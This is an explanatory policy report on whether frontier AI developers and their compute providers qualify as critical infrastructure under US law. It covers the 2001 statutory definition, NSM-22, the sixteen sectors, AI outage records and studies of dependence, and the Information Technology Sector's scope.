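# Whether frontier AI developers already count as critical infrastructure under US federal classifications

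## What US law means by critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the US government's term for systems the country could not easily do without, such as the power grid, the water supply and the networks that carry payments. Private companies own much of it, and since the late 1990s federal agencies have tried to work out which of those companies to warn, help or regulate. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This report examines whether they already count as critical infrastructure, and whether the compute providers that supply their data centers, chips and cloud services do.

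Federal policy sorts the economy by sector, by national function and by named organization, so whether AI developers count as critical infrastructure depends on the classification. An AI developer can belong to a critical infrastructure sector without owning anything that meets the legal definition of critical infrastructure or appearing on any government list.

### The statutory definition

Most federal uses of the term "critical infrastructure" go back to a definition Congress enacted in October 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act (*Critical infrastructures protection*, 42 U.S.C. 5195c). It covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", that are "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact". The harm can be to the country's security, to its economic security, or to the health or safety of the public, and any one of these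 is enough. President Clinton's 1998 directive had used a shorter definition, the systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government", according to *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a history of the policy by the Congressional Research Service.

The definition covers systems and assets, so strictly speaking a company is not critical infrastructure, though it may own or run some. These systems and assets can be physical or virtual, so software and data could qualify. They are critical if their failure or destruction would have a debilitating effect on the country. Congress did not define "debilitating". It set no threshold in dollars or deaths and gave no official the job of deciding.

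The definition also has limited legal force of its own. It begins "In this section", and in that section Congress put no security duty on any owner. It declared a policy of public-private partnership, founded a center to model how infrastructure systems fail, and authorized $20 million for the center's first year. The definition matters elsewhere because later laws and presidential directives borrow it, sometimes with changes. For instance, under the law on grid emergencies, a power system asset counts as critical if its loss would "negatively affect" national security, which is a much easier test to meet than a debilitating impact. Calling a company critical infrastructure can therefore mean different things under different laws.

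Officials had trouble applying the definition directly to individual assets. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked states to nominate important sites, and its National Asset Database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. The entries included petting zoos and water parks, according to an inspector general's report cited by the Congressional Research Service. In 2007 Congress ordered quality controls and a separate, classified list of priority assets. After 2009 DHS screened nominations for that list against thresholds for four kinds of harm: deaths, economic loss, the length of mass evacuations, and damage to national security.

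By May 2021, the priority list of assets whose loss would be a regional or national catastrophe held 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top tier. The list does not include everything that meets the definition of critical infrastructure. Some states had declined to take part, and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within DHS, told auditors that the results were of little use. Still, the total gives a rough idea of how many such assets there are.

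Auburn (2025) argued in an issue brief that nobody has a consistent understanding of which businesses, systems and assets count as critical infrastructure, and that thirty years of widening use have made the term much less helpful for setting priorities. It considered these problems more fundamental than bad data.

### From PPD-21 to NSM-22

The list of critical infrastructure sectors comes from presidential directives. Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21; Obama, 2013) repeated the statutory definition word for word, named 16 sectors and assigned each to one or two federal agencies. The *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22; Biden, 2024) rescinded PPD-21 but kept its sectors and agency assignments almost unchanged. It changed the name of the Government Facilities sector to Government Services and Facilities.

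Biden's memorandum also changed "security" in the statutory definition to "national security". This probably has no legal effect, since he presented the sentence as a restatement of the statute, and a president cannot amend a statute by memorandum.

The larger change was a move away from the voluntary partnership that agencies had mostly relied on under PPD-21. Biden told them to identify the most important assets and organizations again, and to use whatever regulatory, purchasing and grant-making powers they had to set minimum security requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) describes this as a departure from an approach that dated from the Clinton years. The memorandum changed little about the sectors themselves. CISA's account of the change, *National Security Memorandum on Critical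 Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, mentions a review in which 30 departments and agencies considered new sectors before agreeing on the structure that Biden adopted.

It is hard to establish whether NSM-22 is still in force. *Executive Order 14239* (Trump, 2025) gave the national security adviser 180 days to review all critical infrastructure policies, naming NSM-22 among them, and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. That deadline passed in September 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the policy documents due under the order were not yet available.

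The most recent evidence on NSM-22's status comes secondhand from Bureaucracy Times' *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026), which quotes a footnote in a Government Accountability Office report of September 28, 2026. According to the footnote, NSM-22 was "under review" as of August 2026 and was no longer on the White House's public website. Bureaucracy Times adds that it had not been repealed or superseded.

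NSM-22 probably remains in force as of December 2026. Taking a document off a website does not revoke it. Obama and Biden each ended a predecessor's directive with an explicit sentence in the new one, and Trump has published nothing comparable for NSM-22. However, a president can rescind a security memorandum without announcing it. As the Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2024, a later administration could also drop NSM-22 without any action by Congress. The statutory definition would still apply, since only Congress can change it, but the list of sectors would have a weaker legal basis until a president issued a replacement.

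### The 16 sectors and their agencies

The sectors cover wide stretches of the economy and government. Biden assigned them as follows.

| Responsible agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; Commercial Facilities; Communications; Critical Manufacturing; Dams; Emergency Services; Information Technology; Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste |
| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government Services and Facilities |
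| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation Systems |
| Defense | Defense Industrial Base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial Services |
| Agriculture and Health and Human Services | Food and Agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and Public Health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and Wastewater Systems |

Each agency in the left-hand column is a sector risk management agency, which Obama's directive had called a sector-specific agency. It is expected to know its sector well and serve as the government's everyday contact for the companies in it. It assesses the sector's risks every two years, shares threat information, offers technical help and supports the response to incidents. CISA does this work on behalf of DHS for Information Technology and Communications, the two sectors closest to AI.

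Serving as a sector risk management agency does not by itself give an agency the power to regulate. A company can contact the agency for its sector, but can't infer much about its own obligations from having one. Some of these agencies do regulate their sectors under other laws, as the Environmental Protection Agency does with drinking water. Biden told the agencies to develop minimum requirements only as far as their existing authorities allowed, and to draft a request to Congress where those authorities fell short.

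In March 2025, DHS shut down the mechanisms through which agencies and industry had coordinated since 2006, including the legal protection for confidential discussions. Geller (2026) reported in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* that the department proposed a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. The shutdown did not end the 16 sector designations, which the Congressional Research Service still described as current a year later.

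### Sector, function and entity

Biden defined a sector as a collection of "assets, systems, networks, entities, or organizations" that serve a common function for national security, the economy or public health. This is looser than the statutory definition because it includes organizations as well as the things they own, and it omits the words "so vital" and "debilitating". Neither president listed the members of each sector, so a company belongs to a sector because of what it does.

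CISA took the same broad view in April 2024, when it proposed a rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The act directs CISA to make certain organizations report cyber incidents. Under the proposal, companies would "self-identify" with the sector closest to their activity. The Congressional Research Service notes that the proposal could cover a company even if nothing it operates meets the statutory threshold, provided an incident might compromise its ability to deliver critical services within its sector.

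The safer reading seems to be that a sector can include companies that don't meet the statutory test for critical infrastructure. The definition of "sector" does not require them to meet it, and CISA, which coordinates the whole system, has not proceeded as if they must. There is a textual argument for a narrower reading, because Biden defined a subsector as a part of a sector "comprised of critical infrastructure", which suggests that everything in a sector has already met the test. On that reading, most companies that think of themselves as members of a sector would be outside it.

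Classification by function identifies what the country needs done, without specifying who does it. In 2019 CISA published a list of 55 National Critical Functions in four groups: connect, distribute, manage and supply. Its test for inclusion closely follows the 2001 statute, but covers activities whose disruption would be debilitating rather than systems and assets. CISA uses the list to trace how a failure in one part of the economy would spread to others, and to find the assets a function depends on.

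The functions have had less presidential backing than the sectors. The Congressional Research Service noted that NSM-22 does not mention them. In the 2025 order that started the review of NSM-22, Trump included them among several sets of "overlapping and overbroad" functions and gave DHS a year to propose changes.

Biden directed CISA to identify individual organizations as "systemically important entities" if they control infrastructure whose failure could cause cascading harm across the country. The resulting list also serves as the older list under section 9 of Executive Order 13636. It is not public, so outsiders can assess whether a company fits the definition but cannot check whether it is listed.

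A company can belong to a critical infrastructure sector without owning any critical infrastructure. For example, a twelve-person firm whose whole business is making and hosting appointment-booking software for hair salons is clearly closest to the Information Technology sector, and CISA would answer its questions. If its servers failed for a month, salons would go back to paper diaries, some customers would miss their appointments, and the firm might go bankrupt. None of this would be debilitating to the United States, so the firm's systems are not critical infrastructure. The firm is also very unlikely to be on a list of organizations whose failure would cascade nationally.

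If the same twelve people wrote the software that dispatches power across several states, and the utilities had no substitute, that software might well meet the statutory definition. The firm's size and trade would be unchanged, but losing its product would have more serious consequences. Membership in the Information Technology Sector is therefore weak evidence that a company owns anything critical, and a claim that an AI developer belongs to the sector needs a separate argument from a claim that it owns critical infrastructure.

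### Four kinds of company

The label "AI company" is too broad for these tests. The statutory definition applies to systems and assets, so it matters which ones a company owns. Sector membership depends on the company's line of business, which differs along the supply chain. Four simplified types cover most AI companies.

The first is a developer that rents its computing, as Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly done. It holds its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who copies them can run), its training code, and the software through which customers reach the model. Its most valuable asset is a set of files. Another company owns the chips and buildings, so a fault in that company's equipment can take down the developer's service.

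A developer that owns its cloud, as Google does, has the same files and also the hardware. It also sells computing to outside customers, many of whom have no interest in its AI models. An outage at such a company could take down a chatbot or the systems that many other businesses run on, and these are very different events under the statutory test.

A cloud provider rents out chips, storage and networking. Amazon Web Services is the largest general provider, while CoreWeave built its business mainly around AI work. The harm from a provider's failure depends heavily on its customers. It reaches well beyond AI if they include banks, hospitals and government agencies, but the immediate damage may be a delay in training runs if most of the provider's capacity goes to those runs for two or three developers.

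A data center landlord, such as Digital Realty, supplies a building with power, cooling and network connections. Tenants usually bring their own servers, and the landlord may know little about what runs on them. Of the four, the landlord is the furthest from AI development and has the strongest claim to being infrastructure in the ordinary sense.

Some corporations fit more than one type. Amazon trains its own models and also rents computing power to other developers, and a cloud provider may own some of its data centers and lease the rest. A test result for one part of a corporation may not hold for another.

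## Whether the failure of an AI developer meets the statutory definition

The 2001 definition covers systems and assets so vital to the United States that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact. To apply it to an AI developer, one has to identify something the developer owns and work out what would happen to the country without it.

AI developers easily satisfy the first element. Virtual assets count, so model weights qualify, as does the software that runs a model and returns its answers to customers.

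The requirements that an asset be vital and that its loss be debilitating are nearly a single element, because the asset must be "so vital" that losing it would be debilitating. A developer's revenue or technical lead therefore matters only if it makes the loss worse. The remaining questions are whether an event incapacitates or destroys an asset, and how bad the consequences would be.

The definition classifies assets, not incidents, so a terrible incident involving an asset doesn't make the asset critical unless the harm comes from losing it. The definition also doesn't specify how long the loss must last. The country would hardly notice if most systems failed for a minute, and it could adapt to almost any loss over ten years. A week-long loss is a reasonable test because it would outlast most temporary fixes.

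### Five cases

Suppose a fault takes all of one developer's models offline for a week. This fits the definition's wording on incapacity, because the system that serves the models has stopped working. If the developer rents its computing, the broken equipment may belong to a compute provider, but customers still can't use the developer's software. Whether the outage meets the rest of the definition depends on what customers were using the models for, and how many could carry on with a rival's model or without one. A week of slower programming would be expensive, but the outage could be debilitating if several large utilities could not balance the grid without the model.

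Losing several developers at once is more likely to have a debilitating impact, because customers also lose the obvious substitutes. The cause could be a shared cloud region, a flaw in common software or a physical attack on data centers. Deciding whose assets are critical is harder. If customers of any one developer could normally switch to another, no single developer's system is vital, although the group may be. The definition uses the plural, "systems and assets", which leaves room for treating them together. But an individual developer might still fall below a threshold like the one DHS used for its priority list, even if the group would exceed it. A simultaneous failure is therefore better evidence that the resources the developers share are critical than that each developer is critical. ARI (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, avoids this problem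 by applying the debilitating-impact test to AI infrastructure as a whole sector.

Silent tampering is less straightforward. If an intruder altered a widely used model so that it wrote code with hidden weaknesses, the model seems to be incapacitated even though it keeps answering. A water treatment plant that pumps contaminated water has likewise lost the capacity to do its job, though it is still running. Even if "incapacity" covers only systems that stop running, the developer would probably have to withdraw the model once it discovered the change, and customers would then face an ordinary outage.

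Tampering could also do more damage than an outage, since customers would have no reason to switch providers until someone noticed it. An accident at Anthropic suggests that noticing could take a while. Three engineering mistakes reduced the quality of Claude Code, its programming tool, and the company took seven weeks to explain why, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). Many users had assumed that the problem was their own. Deliberate tampering could be even harder to notice, because an intruder would try to hide it. Switching to a rival afterwards would not repair code that customers had already installed.

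Theft of model weights fits the statutory definition poorly. A thief who copies the files leaves the originals in place, so the developer can keep serving customers. The consequences might still be grave, for example if a hostile government ran the model without the developer's safeguards and used it for cyberattacks. But the definition covers harm from losing an asset, and this harm would come from someone else gaining it. The text refers to the destruction of the asset itself, so it would be a stretch to argue that theft qualifies because it destroys the secrecy that gives the weights much of their value.

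The weights could still be critical if a week without the model would be debilitating, because the country would need them to run it, though backup copies make their complete destruction unlikely. Stealing the weights would in that case be an attack on critical infrastructure, but the danger of theft would not be the reason they were critical. The standard for the Section 9 list, which concerns the effects of a cyber incident, may cover theft more readily.

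A model that causes harm while working as built fits the definition no better. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in November 2026 technical staff were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had uncovered, and that some of their patches caused outages. The AI tools had done what their makers intended. The systems that broke belonged to other organizations, and some of them may well be critical infrastructure, but nothing at the AI developers had stopped working.

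The definition covers a dam because of the harm that follows if it fails, such as a flooded town or a lost water supply. It leaves out a dangerous model because a model that helps someone design a weapon has not failed in that sense.

### What outages have interrupted

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours, a mild version of the simultaneous case. Citing the companies' status pages, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that ChatGPT's outage lasted about two hours and the longer of two Claude incidents just under three. Google posted no outage notice for Gemini. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours.

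The developers gave different explanations for the outages. OpenAI reported a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem, while SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing center and apologized to affected "compute partners". Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause. The timing of the outages may have been a coincidence, so it is only weak evidence that one fault could disrupt several developers' services.

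The main reported effect was that people could not use the services. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, recorded no physical harm. In a notice about an outage affecting Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa said it had seen no direct impact on campus users and suggested other tools for critical tasks.

Outages at a single developer are much more common. On November 23, 2026, all of Anthropic's main models returned unusually many errors for 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Anthropic deployed a fix within the first 20 minutes. Some requests still succeeded, so this was a partial failure.

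Two outage trackers list Claude incidents lasting several days, but neither entry is good evidence of a week-long shutdown. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026) gives a duration of 115 hours for an incident that began when some new users could not sign up through Apple on the iPhone app, though they could still sign up with Google or email. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage* (2026) records six days of trouble in October without identifying what failed.

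The developers' own availability figures are more useful. Over the 90 days to early September 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time, which Notebookcheck converted to just under eight hours of downtime. The figure for Claude's website was 99.4%, or about 13 hours. OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, was available 99.94% of the time, equivalent to a little over an hour of downtime. Anthropic's API was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) called this substandard for business services.

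An operator that cannot tolerate interruptions would be reckless to rely on a service with this outage record and no fallback. Some may do so anyway, but the record suggests that most essential work could survive losing a model for a few hours. It is much weaker evidence about a week-long outage, because a company that can postpone work for an afternoon may not be able to postpone it for several days.

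User reports suggest more disruption in 2026. The analytics company Ookla examined 3.72 million US problem reports over 471 days and counted a day as disrupted when reports about a service exceeded ten times its median for the whole period (Advanced Television, *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026). Across four AI services, disrupted days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Some of the increase could reflect growth in users rather than worse reliability, because a service that gained users during the period would cross the threshold more easily toward the end.

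*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language model services, so developers that rent from the same compute provider could fail at the same time. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which classified 156 severe incidents in language model serving, mentions lost revenue, higher support costs and damage to reputation as consequences. These commercial losses are far less severe than a debilitating impact on the country.

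*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a communications failure grounded airplanes for hours and a Microsoft outage interrupted email and workplace software worldwide. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) described Americans locked out of bank accounts and unable to board flights. These failures were probably not debilitating in the statutory sense, since they were short and the country coped, and the AI outage of September 3 appears to have disrupted less.

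### Adoption and dependence

Most of the available numbers measure adoption of AI models rather than dependence on them. An organization that uses a model has adopted it. It depends on the model if losing it would stop important work that staff could not do another way in time. A hospital that uses a model to draft doctors' notes has adopted it but does not depend on it, because the doctors can go back to typing the notes. The hospital would depend on the model if it could not safely admit patients without it.

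The Government Accountability Office's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) reviews 17 assessments of AI use that federal agencies made in early 2024, covering the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and elections. Every assessment identified current or possible uses of AI, such as monitoring infrastructure and supporting decisions. Only one estimated how likely any of the risks were, and none fully evaluated the level of risk, which requires combining likelihood with the size of the harm. The assessments do not show which uses of AI the country could not do without.

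Not all of these uses involved frontier models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted after a 2024 workshop that infrastructure operators had used AI for many years to make predictions and spot anomalies. Many such tools would keep working if OpenAI and Anthropic both closed. Generative AI was newer, and CSET advised operators to be cautious about using it for sensitive or mission-critical tasks.

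Lee's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) argued that industrial operators were adopting AI faster than they were improving security monitoring. Lee has a commercial interest in this warning because he runs Dragos, which sells security to those operators. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) described a rapid spread, in government and the military, of AI systems that act without human oversight or supply the main basis for federal decisions. It warned that interruptions in data centers could put vital national functions at risk. This is closer to a claim of dependence, since officials would find it harder to lose the main basis for a decision than a drafting aid. But the report describes AI systems in general, and the statutory definition would have to be applied to a particular system.

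The evidence on software makers is better, and some of it comes from an actual loss of access. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reported a startup founder's claim about the effect of a brief Claude outage in February 2026. The 90% figure was the founder's remark and was not based on a measurement.

Measured effects have been much smaller, though the measurements are older. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in March 2023, which let researchers compare Italian programmers with those who kept access. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%, based on data from 88,022 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. It also discusses an earlier study of the ban, over a shorter period, that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' work, though less experienced programmers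 appeared to do better without ChatGPT.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is the closest real example of a whole country losing one developer's main product for an extended period, and it did not debilitate Italy. However, ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began. Programmers in 2026 hand over whole tasks to AI agents, so losing access would presumably disrupt their work much more than the ban disrupted Italian programmers' work.

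How much more is hard to say, because finished software has not increased in proportion to AI-written code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains on individual tasks led to smaller gains in released products, because people remained a bottleneck. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but total usage did not increase. Losing AI coding for a week might therefore only modestly reduce the software people use.

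But they also put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that neither easily replaces the other. If we take that estimate literally, a team that had reorganized around AI could struggle badly without it. This is an extrapolation, since the estimate comes from companies adding AI rather than losing it, but it is a reason not to assume that programmers would simply return to their 2022 pace.

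Researchers at Singapore Management University used eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 as natural experiments. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, and trading volume fell significantly during them. Some investors were evidently relying on ChatGPT less than a year after its launch, but the exchanges kept working.

*Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3–5% a year higher than those that did not. The study used ChatGPT outages to test whether AI was the cause. If an outage removed this advantage from every fund at once, much of the effect would be on which investors made money, and it's hard to see how national economic security would suffer.

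Investors expected losing access to generative AI to hurt companies financially. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed firms. Share prices reflect expectations about future years, including fears of a long ban, so this doesn't mean that the firms lost 9% of their output.

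The ChatGPT outages in the trading study lasted four hours at most, too short to test a week without AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer by asking ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days. Participants wrote at least five diary entries a day and gave interviews afterwards. They put tasks off, abandoned some, and accepted lower standards in others. One adjusted schedules and worked overtime. Their work became slower and worse but mostly continued.

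The study probably understates dependence on AI. Six of the ten participants were students, and none ran a facility such as a power plant. People who could not manage without AI also had good reason not to volunteer. One participant said that a coding assignment that week would have been a reason not to take part, having never done one without ChatGPT. The participants also worked among colleagues who still had access, which might have made their week easier than it would have been in a general outage.

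### Switching to a rival

An individual can switch from one chatbot to another in minutes. One participant in the Korean study moved between ChatGPT and Grok rather than ask other people for help. For individual users, losing one developer is an inconvenience as long as the others are running.

A business that has built a model into its own software would usually need longer to switch to a rival's model. It may have to rewrite its instructions for the new model, test whether that model makes different mistakes, and get approval to send it confidential data. A company that has done this work in advance could redirect requests almost immediately, but others might need days or weeks, especially in regulated industries. Rivals would also need spare computing capacity for the displaced customers, and a developer that struggles to serve its existing users may not have much.

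A second supplier offers less protection if it relies on the same equipment as the first. Notebookcheck noted that outsiders can hardly tell which AI services share infrastructure, so a customer could pay for two and lose both. It suggested keeping a model on one's own hardware. This model would be weaker than the best cloud services, but it might be good enough for a utility that only needs to summarize maintenance reports.

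On this evidence, a week-long outage at one developer would probably not be debilitating as of December 2026. It would cost a lot of money, and some companies would discover that their fallback plans didn't work, but most users could switch, wait or do the work more slowly. Whether losing all the leading developers for a week would be debilitating is much less certain. Past outages were too short to answer that question, and adoption surveys can't answer it either. If a single hospital network or utility depended unusually heavily on one model, an outage of that model could be debilitating, and outsiders might not learn of the dependence until the model failed.

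### The Carnegie paper on AI in infrastructure

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, argues that dependence on AI is growing faster than the safeguards around it. It concludes that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transportation safe and protecting communications networks. AI in turn needs power, water, data centers and telecommunications, so a failure in AI could spread to the infrastructure around it, and a failure in that infrastructure could spread to AI.

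The paper compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber risks that they still struggle to control. It predicts that the stakes will be higher this time. In its example, a model failing at a bank might produce an unneeded fraud alert, whereas the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

They mainly recommend making AI systems resilient now, before operators have built them so deeply into infrastructure that changing course becomes too difficult and expensive. They propose applying practices organizations already used to bring other risky technologies into critical systems. The recommendations are for federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies. In a related earlier essay, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky called for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems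 that make AI possible, so that a failure in one component does not spread.

The paper gives good reasons to worry about AI inside critical infrastructure, but they only partly support classifying AI developers as owners of it. In the utility example, the critical asset is the control system, which belongs to the utility. That system might run on a small specialized model unconnected to any frontier developer. A frontier developer's own systems would become vital if many utilities relied on its remote model and had no other way to operate.

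Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in when something goes wrong. A utility that relies on an AI model has a fallback if it still employs people who can run the plant by hand. If enough utilities let those people go, the model could become critical infrastructure without any change at its developer.

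## AI developers and the Information Technology Sector

A company belongs to a critical infrastructure sector if it does that sector's kind of work, regardless of how long the country could manage without that company. Companies that sell access to AI models almost certainly belong to the Information Technology (IT) Sector, although the documents that define the sector were written years before ChatGPT was released.

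### A sector defined by functions

Anyone describing the Dams sector can start by counting dams. The IT Sector has no obvious equivalent, so DHS and the industry defined it by what its members do. CISA's *Information Technology Sector-Specific Plan* (2016), which DHS wrote with an industry council, lists six critical functions:

- providing IT products and services
- managing cyber incidents
- running the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use
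- managing digital identities and related trust services
- providing internet-based content, information and communications services
- providing internet routing, access and connections

The Department of Homeland Security's *Information Technology Sector Baseline Risk Assessment* (2009) treats a function as a set of processes running from research and development through manufacturing and distribution to upgrades and maintenance. It lists eleven narrower activities under IT products and services, including the production of semiconductors, operating systems and business software. It also lists activities under internet-based content, including web search, mapping, online commerce and messaging. Neither list mentions AI. The assessment also names the kinds of company in the sector, such as software companies, security vendors and internet service providers.

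These documents are old, but nothing has replaced them. Each sector was supposed to update its plan every four years, and CISA acknowledged in 2024 that none had. CISA's web page *Information Technology Sector* still linked to the 2016 plan in November 2025. It describes the sector's functions as producing and providing "hardware, software, and information technology systems and services", which is broad enough to include AI models, though it doesn't mention them.

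One could object that these functions are *critical* ones. DHS chose them by applying a minimum threshold for the consequences of disruption, and described them as necessary to maintain or rebuild networks such as the internet, which a chatbot does not keep running. But if the sector included only makers of nationally significant products, a developer would have to prove its importance before joining, and sector membership would be almost as demanding as the statutory definition.

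This is probably a misreading. DHS used the threshold to decide which functions to study, not which companies belong to the sector. CISA's 2016 plan describes a sector of small and medium businesses as well as multinationals, and it includes software companies without any test of their importance.

### What AI developers do

Selling coding agents is the easiest activity to classify. These programs write, test and edit software on a user's behalf. A company that sells them is a software company, and the sale falls under IT products and services.

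The main risk DHS and the industry identified for this function was that a supply chain attack would lead a company to produce or distribute an untrustworthy product. They rated the consequences high and the likelihood low. The risk also applies to coding agents, since an intruder could alter one to plant hidden weaknesses in customers' software.

The Department of Homeland Security's 2009 assessment treated interruptions in supply as a lesser concern because producers kept stockpiles and could usually find another source. This is less reassuring for frontier AI, since only a few companies make the leading models.

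A developer provides an IT service when it runs a model on computers it owns or rents and answers customers' requests over the internet. DHS counts both development and operations as IT services, so the developer belongs to the sector even if a cloud provider owns the hardware.

A chatbot that looks things up online might also come under the function of internet-based content and information, because it does much of what a search engine does. The case for this is weaker, since in 2009 DHS listed only "critical" web search capabilities, and much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as drafting a letter or fixing a spreadsheet, isn't search. But a developer needs only one function to belong to the sector, so it could still qualify through another.

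Training a model counts as research and development, which DHS included in the sector's functions. Customers don't buy training runs, so training qualifies only as a step toward a product or service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly meet this condition because they train models to sell access to them. They belong to the sector as companies, so keeping a model for internal use doesn't affect their membership.

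A company that trained models only for its own research, and never sold or released anything, would have a much weaker claim to belong to the sector. Even if it had the most capable model in the country, it would provide no IT product or service to anyone. CISA could reasonably argue that the company was developing a future product, but without such plans the company would look more like a private research institute.

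Releasing model weights for download is a form of distribution, which is also part of the function. The definition does not require the producer to charge for its product, so a company that gives its weights away is still providing a product. This classification is fairly secure, although the developer may have no further role once other people are running the model.

Released model weights fit the sector's safety arrangements less well than hosted models do. DHS and the industry listed product recalls among the existing protections against compromised products. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

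Identity management and incident management add little to the case for counting AI developers as part of the sector. A developer that checks its own customers' passwords uses identity management but doesn't provide it to others. One that sells a model for detecting intrusions or helping companies respond to them comes closer to providing incident management, and would resemble the security vendors that DHS already includes. Training and selling AI models doesn't involve running the domain name system or routing internet traffic.

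### Signs of membership in practice

Companies and trade associations in the sector have discussed security with the government through the IT Sector Coordinating Council. The council's member list in CISA's 2016 plan includes Google, Microsoft, and the chipmakers Intel and AMD. At the time, OpenAI was a new nonprofit and Anthropic did not exist.

According to the list, two corporations that now train large AI models were taking part in the sector's work ten years ago. Both had large software and internet businesses that qualified them regardless of any AI work, so their participation doesn't show that anyone regarded AI development as an IT Sector activity.

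Companies organized and ran the council themselves, and joining was voluntary, so a developer's absence would be very weak evidence that it was outside the sector. Membership would be better evidence, and CISA has suggested that companies can use it to work out which sector they are in. But the 2016 list also includes Deloitte, KPMG, Equifax and Lockheed Martin, whose main businesses are in other fields.

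The same is largely true of the Information Technology Information Sharing and Analysis Center (IT-ISAC), where member companies exchange information about cyber threats. The council made it the sector's point of coordination for day-to-day operations. Joining would be acting like a member of the sector, but a developer could belong to the sector without joining.

If OpenAI or Anthropic takes a seat in ANCHOR-CI, the replacement for the council system, that would be better evidence than a list from 2016. CISA was still setting up ANCHOR-CI in September 2026, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

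DHS dealt with AI developers more directly in November 2024, when it published a voluntary framework on roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure. Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the department wrote it with an advisory board that included AI developers, and gave separate advice to five groups. DHS advised cloud and compute providers to secure the environments in which developers build models. It asked AI developers to design their models with security in mind, evaluate how they might fail, and support independent assessments. It asked critical infrastructure operators to protect customer data, monitor how AI systems performed, and keep developers informed. The other two groups were civil society and the public sector.

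The DHS framework is weak evidence about whether AI developers belong to a critical infrastructure sector. It puts developers and infrastructure operators in different groups, but the groups describe roles, and a company can have more than one. It also lists cloud providers separately, even though Rackspace, a cloud company, sat on the IT council in 2016. The framework is better evidence that DHS thought of developers mainly as suppliers to critical infrastructure.

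### CISA's broad reading of sector membership

CISA nearly settled which entities belong to a critical infrastructure sector in its April 2024 proposed rule under CIRCIA, the 2022 incident-reporting law. The law applies only to entities "in a critical infrastructure sector" but does not define that phrase. CISA proposed to rely on the profiles in the sector plans, and concluded that the "overwhelming majority of entities, though not all" belong to at least one sector.

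The profiles are broad. The Food and Agriculture profile covered more than 935,000 restaurants and other food service establishments and about 2.1 million farms. Healthcare and Public Health included funeral homes, and Commercial Facilities included nearly 1,400 casinos and 5.6 million rental apartment buildings. CISA's examples of organizations that generally fall outside every sector include think tanks, political parties, law firms, and advertising or graphic design businesses.

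CISA first argued for this reading from the text of the law. Congress could have limited the law to owners and operators of critical infrastructure by using the definition in the presidential directive it cited, but it wrote "in a critical infrastructure sector" instead. CISA gave more weight to its practical need for reports from many kinds of organization, so that it could spot trends and warn others.

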